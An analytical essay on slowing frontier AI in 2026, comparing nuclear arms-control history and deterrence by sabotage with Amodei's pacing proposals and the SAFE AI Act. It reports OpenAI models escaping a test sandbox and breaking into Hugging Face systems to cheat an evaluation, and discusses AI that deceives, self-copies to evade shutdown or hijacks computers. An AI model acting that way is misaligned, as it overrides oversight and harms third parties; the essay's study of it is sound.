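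The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. It allowed withdrawal with six months' notice, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft treaty on AI. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against smaller states and terrorists, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have further cut nuclear arsenals but had never taken effect. A similar promise not to harden datacentres could fail because of a third country, even if the United States and China both kept it.

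### No limits in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months. The two countries did not agree on a replacement treaty in that time. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia offered to keep the old limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Russian government said that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should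 Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November a Russian-led military alliance still expressed regret that the offer had come to nothing, in a declaration carried by Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

That month the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Yet all three countries are trying to modernise their arsenals and deploy more long-range weapons, according to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026). They can sincerely agree not to use nuclear weapons without limiting how many they build.

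### Whether to attack China's nuclear programme

In the early 1960s the United States had to decide whether to attack China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, a decision much closer to the one that deterrence by sabotage would require. Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to show how seriously American officials considered an attack.

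American efforts to deter China gave it a reason to build the bomb. Mao Zedong ordered its nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. When the United States placed nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958, he became more convinced that he had been right to do so.

President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. In April 1963 his military chiefs listed ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from propaganda and diplomacy to sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and the use of a small nuclear weapon. They considered open force unrealistic if the United States acted alone, because China might retaliate and might not keep a promise made under pressure. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

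The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to discuss it when Kennedy's envoy visited Moscow that July, and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. American officials then discussed a commando raid with Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether China wouldn't shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to such distant sites. In December the chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

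The case for an attack weakened when Robert Johnson, a State Department official, examined it in detail. He concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China but China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

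Johnson saw some advantages, since destroying the programme would remove an immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build a bomb. He also thought other countries might accept an attack if China were openly violating worldwide arms control agreements, but those agreements did not yet exist. This supports one part of MIRI's approach, establishing rules before threatening to enforce them.

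On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider an attack only if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson agreed the same day. He was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. His advisers also wanted to approach the Soviet Union again, but its ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable.

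China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts knew that a test site was ready, but in August they had predicted that the test would not come before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American officials thought was unfinished. The analysts had assumed that it would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. A raid on Baotou alone, which was one of the options, would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

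The United States never made a clear public threat, so nobody knows whether one would have deterred Mao from building the bomb. When an official suggested hinting at an attack in a speech, Robert Johnson objected that a warning could help China prevent the attack and would give China a justification for the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which would create the same problem.

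After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. By 1975 it had about 180 warheads, according to Atomic Archive. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. But the fear that other countries would follow China was reasonable, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

The comparison with AI weakens the case for deterrence by sabotage in one important way. The United States had tens of thousands of warheads and China had none, yet the United States decided that an attack was too dangerous. Today each country would be threatening a nuclear power. But American officials could tolerate a Chinese bomb because they expected to remain far stronger. A government that expected its rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless would not have that reason for restraint.

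### Acting before the evidence is complete

Under MAD, governments threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's AI project succeeds. A government whose nuclear missiles can survive an attack can wait until it is certain before responding, but a government watching a rival's AI project may lose its chance to respond while it waits.

A simple calculation shows why this leads to mistakes. Let D be the harm a state expects if its rival succeeds, C the cost of attacking, including the risk of war, and p the chance that the project will succeed if left alone. If an attack would certainly stop the project, the state should attack when p × D is greater than C, or

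p > C / D.

If D is 100 and C is 30, a state should attack once it thinks the rival project is more than 30% likely to succeed. But even if its estimates are accurate, about seven in ten attacks made at that threshold would hit projects that were going to fail anyway. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes but increase the risk of acting too late. A state that fears greater harm should be willing to attack on weaker evidence.

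Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say their argument rests on the features of AI. They add that MAD has helped prevent nuclear war even though reality has often strained its assumptions, including the assumption that leaders are rational.

This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the proposal only because it differs from MAD. But it also means that the long nuclear peace provides little evidence that sabotage would work. Attempts to stop weapons programmes before they succeed, including the attacks on Iraq and Iran, are more relevant and much less encouraging.

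### Deterring an AI system

In *We're all going to die?* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky raises a different doubt about applying nuclear theory to AI. Gunitsky argues that deterrence depends on the ability to hurt an opponent. Nuclear weapons made every country a hostage, because a government that attacked risked its own cities and people. An AI system that pursued its own goals would have no territory, population or industry to lose.

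His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. People could threaten to switch such a system off, but the threat would deter it only if it expected them to follow through and cared about continuing to exist. A system that could copy itself to another server might also survive being switched off.

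Gunitsky's argument is about whether people can deter an AI, so it does not show that the United States and China cannot deter each other. A government still has cities, chips and power stations to lose. But his point does limit what their threats could achieve. The threat of sabotage might persuade a government not to start a dangerous project, but if the project went ahead and its builder lost control of the AI, rivals could no longer stop it by threatening the builder.

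Gunitsky finds a closer comparison in the relationship between governments and their armies. An army strong enough to defend a government is also strong enough to seize power. Autocrats who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide the command and keep units from sharing information, which makes their armies fight less well. He sees the same trade-off in AI safety measures that work by limiting what a system can do. An autocrat may accept a weaker army because a coup is the greater danger, but a government that expects a rival to overtake it may be less willing to accept a weaker AI.

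## The 2026 proposals to limit the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that developers keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. This limit on pace would rest on promises by companies and eventually on law. Amodei says explicitly that he is not proposing a halt.

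His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, and he fears that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. His second is the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

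Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because nobody could have learned much from the models of the time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens and how to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

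Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, independent inspectors such as METR who would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Amodei also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Neither proposal was binding when he made it. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he asked Washington for a waiver, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

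### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his fear that China could otherwise dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

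Suppose American developers slow to a fraction f of their former speed while Chinese developers keep theirs. A lead of L months then lasts

L / (1 − f)

months. At half speed a six-month lead lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed it lasts two years. Either way, by the time the lead has gone, American progress is only six months behind where it would have been at full speed. A twelve-month lead buys a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so a slowdown by democracies alone would reach the bottom of that range at best.

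The American lead could last longer if Chinese developers depend on American ones, because slower American progress would then slow China too. A few days before the essay appeared, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively "distilling" Claude and GPT, which means training their own models on Claude's and GPT's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the method, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

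To protect the American lead, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to datacentres outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But any slowdown longer than that lead needs China's agreement, which these restrictions make harder to get.

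### Companies agree and governments refuse

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Parekh adds that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, dissented. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement by mid-September calling for the tools to pace automated AI research deliberately.

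The agreement was less substantial than it looked. Leicht points out that the companies still had to decide what a slower pace meant. They could limit what models can do, how much compute goes into research, or the share of their resources that goes to building new systems rather than serving customers. He also warns that if one major developer refused to join, the danger would be almost as great as with no agreement. The government could respond to a refusal by writing the industry's standard into law, but only if it wanted a slower pace.

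The day after the essay appeared, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted it to stay ahead and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen.

The Chinese government was no more welcoming. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt efforts to govern AI globally, and the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) examined the companies' motives and noted that they were still adding computing power and developing new models. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the observation was accurate, and Western critics made it too.

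Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, thinks Beijing will ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington limits China's access to chips. This is a serious problem for the plan because the proposed slowdown would leave China behind for as long as it lasted, and China would have to agree not to use the time to catch up.

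Singer nevertheless thinks China may stop refusing once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. China's minister of state security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. So far, though, opinion has changed little. In early December, Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reported that Chinese AI experts still wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures.

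Before Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, experts thought the two were unlikely to agree on a slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The White House did announce steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline resembles the first confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues suggest on the way to their treaty, but it does not restrict what either country may build.

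### A speed limit on automated AI research

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

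- **Risk assessment:** developers would assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed testers could block a model's release, and could also block training inside the company.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside every frontier company, as they have begun to do at Anthropic.
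- **A speed limit:** a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, Amodei's term for fully automated AI research. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work, but not to make future models more capable.

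A simple example with invented numbers shows how such a wait can affect progress. Suppose a developer needs six months to build a better model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the developer is allowed to use it. Research continues during the wait, but only with older models. The table gives the month each model arrives.

| Wait | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
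| None | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Half a month | 6 | 9.25 | 11 | 12 |
| Two months | 6 | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Three months | 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15 |

Anthropic's voluntary wait would postpone the fourth model by about three weeks, and the longest wait proposed for the law would postpone it by less than four months. Without a wait, each gap between AI models is half as long as the one before, so the mathematical model predicts an endless series of new generations before the end of the first year. A shortage of chips would presumably prevent that in practice, and any fixed wait also rules it out, since no AI model can help build another until it has existed for the full period. But research still gets faster with every generation, so a fixed wait does not really cap its speed.

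The wait would be more useful combined with the other principles. Evaluators would have two or three months to look for faults in a model before it influenced its successor, and they could block the next training run if they found any. The rule about matching gains in safety could restrict development much more than the wait. If safety research stalled, the rule would forbid more capable models until somebody made progress, which might take years. A government that enforced it strictly would then have a halt within its own borders, even if Amodei preferred to call it something else.

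The law does not exist yet, and Anthropic's own measures are voluntary. The company has postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, mainly to make the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) more secure and improve its alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei describes such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

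In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but it is much shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. Anthropic would need its competitors to slow down before it could safely give up much more time.

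### The speed limit compared with the threat of sabotage

Amodei's speed limit and deterrence by sabotage restrict nearly the same activity. Hendrycks and colleagues also give fully automated AI research as the clearest example of what states should not tolerate. The two schemes differ mainly in who watches for the activity and what happens once it is detected.

| | Legal speed limit | Deterrence by sabotage |
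|---|---|---|
| Restricted activity | Using a much better model to improve the next one | Fully automated AI research in a bid for dominance |
| Who checks | Evaluators inside the company | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| Response to a violation | Penalties under the law | Sabotage by a rival state |
| Whom it covers | Frontier companies under that country's law | Any state that a rival can attack |
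| When the restriction ends | After 60 to 90 days | When rivals no longer feel threatened |

The legal limit would apply before a company reached Hendrycks and Khoja's line. A company whose staff still supervised all its research would not have crossed that line, but it would have to keep its newest model out of that research for the full wait. Evaluators would therefore not have to judge how many humans must remain involved. They would need to know when the company finished training a model and what its researchers then used it for. They could learn this from internal records, which a rival's spies would have to steal.

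But the legal limit also expires. From day 91, the company could use the new model to develop its successor, and the speed limit alone would not stop the company from removing its human researchers. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would be at least as worried then as before. To rule out automated research altogether, American law would have to rely on the testers' power to block training or on the rule about matching gains in safety.

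Evaluators' reports could make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous by reducing false alarms. If China knew that independent experts worked inside every American laboratory, it would have less reason to attack because of a rumour. But China would have to trust the evaluators, who would mostly be Americans given access by American companies or under American law. The exchange of inspectors that AI Frontiers suggests would be more convincing, but the domestic legislation Amodei proposes would not require it.

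A slowdown can weaken the threat of sabotage by giving a company time to improve its security. Anthropic has used its slowdown partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and to put its most sensitive models on restricted clusters of computers. These measures also make the company harder to sabotage, which weakens China's threat.

### The SAFE AI Act

Some members of Congress want the government to control the pace more directly. On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop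 models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws, as Amodei also recommends.

The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This could be a stronger restraint than Amodei's wait, because it would limit capability growth directly, while the developer in the model above obeys the wait and still speeds up with every generation. But enforcing such a limit would require measuring capabilities well enough, which is getting harder.

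The Act is far from taking effect. In late November its sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. Transformer reports that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before the middle of 2028. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. If that continues, it will grow about 23-fold during those 18 months.

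### Has the threat of sabotage restrained anyone?

*Superintelligence Strategy* claimed in March 2025 that rival states already deter one another. If they do, some sign of that deterrence might have appeared by the end of 2026. The debate about pace is a good place to look for it, because company leaders and governments explained publicly why they would or would not slow down.

Amodei gives two reasons, the acceleration of AI research and the misbehaviour of OpenAI's models, and neither involves a foreign threat. He says neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's six-week delay. Trump treated China as a reason to keep going. If he had expected China to wreck any American attempt to build superintelligence, he would have had reason to doubt that getting ahead would be enough to win. Public statements are imperfect evidence, since intelligence agencies may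 know of threats that presidents and companies prefer not to discuss.

People outside government had thought of the danger. In March 2025, the month *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, an FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard adds that a large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. But this fear would restrain the United States only if the people who decide how fast to develop AI shared it.

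Frontier development did not slow down. Amodei says it became drastically faster in the summer of 2026, more than a year after Hendrycks and colleagues described mutual deterrence as the default. Deterrence may have prevented even faster development, but it has not halted the work that a treaty like MIRI's would ban.

Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can answer that nobody has yet crossed the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept AI-assisted research, and in June Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet," about AI that fully builds its own successor. On this view, deterrence permits ordinary progress like that of 2026, so China had no reason to attack.

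This is a good reply to the claim that events have refuted the theory, but it also removes the evidence that the theory is true. Developers have not fully automated their research because they do not yet know how, so threats of sabotage cannot be what stopped them. A real test would come when a developer could fully automate its research and had to decide whether to do so. If Amodei is right about the acceleration, that may happen soon, and Washington and Beijing seem to have done little to tell each other what they would do.

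The American government has shown that it can restrain its own companies. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. This kept people from using finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Still, the government shut the models down without a cyberattack or any risk of war, which no foreign saboteur could count on doing.

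### Too weak, or a gift to China

Many people who fear superintelligence think Amodei asks for far too little. Four days before his first essay, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but calls even the best standards Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that a careful company in the lead will get the others to adopt its standards, but Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also draws the others into a race to superintelligence.

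Other critics ask why Amodei should have so much influence over the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the rules. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would benefit the leading company. Karpf would rather the industry not police itself. Embedded evaluators partly answer this objection, but a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably also remove them.

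Anthropic's lobbying made the suspicion worse. In October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, and thought it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market harder. The principles Amodei published six weeks later are considerably stronger. They would let testers block internal training, and he now says federal law should mostly leave states free to go further.

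Those who worry about China make the opposite complaint, that any slowdown gives away the American lead. Amodei proposes slowing down by no more than the lead allows and keeping chips from China. Mowshowitz, who wants much more caution, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI models means much by itself, since a better model does not build drones or train soldiers. If he is right, losing a few months at the frontier would matter less than Trump and Amodei assume, and the United States could accept a longer slowdown.

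Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the premise that China will probably never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage China to join a mutual slowdown. A pace limit obtained this way would rest partly on coercion, as deterrence by sabotage does, and a government that already sees the slowdown as a plan to contain it would take the threat as good evidence for that view.

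### What Americans think of the pace

American voters seem more willing than their president to slow AI development. In a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Slightly fewer than half considered it very or extremely important to compete with China, the main reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

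These answers show that a president who supported a pace limit would probably have public support at first, but they are weaker evidence of support for any particular rule. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about truck drivers' jobs, and a 90-day wait before a laboratory uses its newest model would do little to protect those jobs. Someone who wants a slower pace also may not accept a halt of several decades, with foreign government inspectors inside American companies.

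People in both parties are concerned about AI, but neither party has much reason yet to act on it. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either Republicans or Democrats would handle it better.
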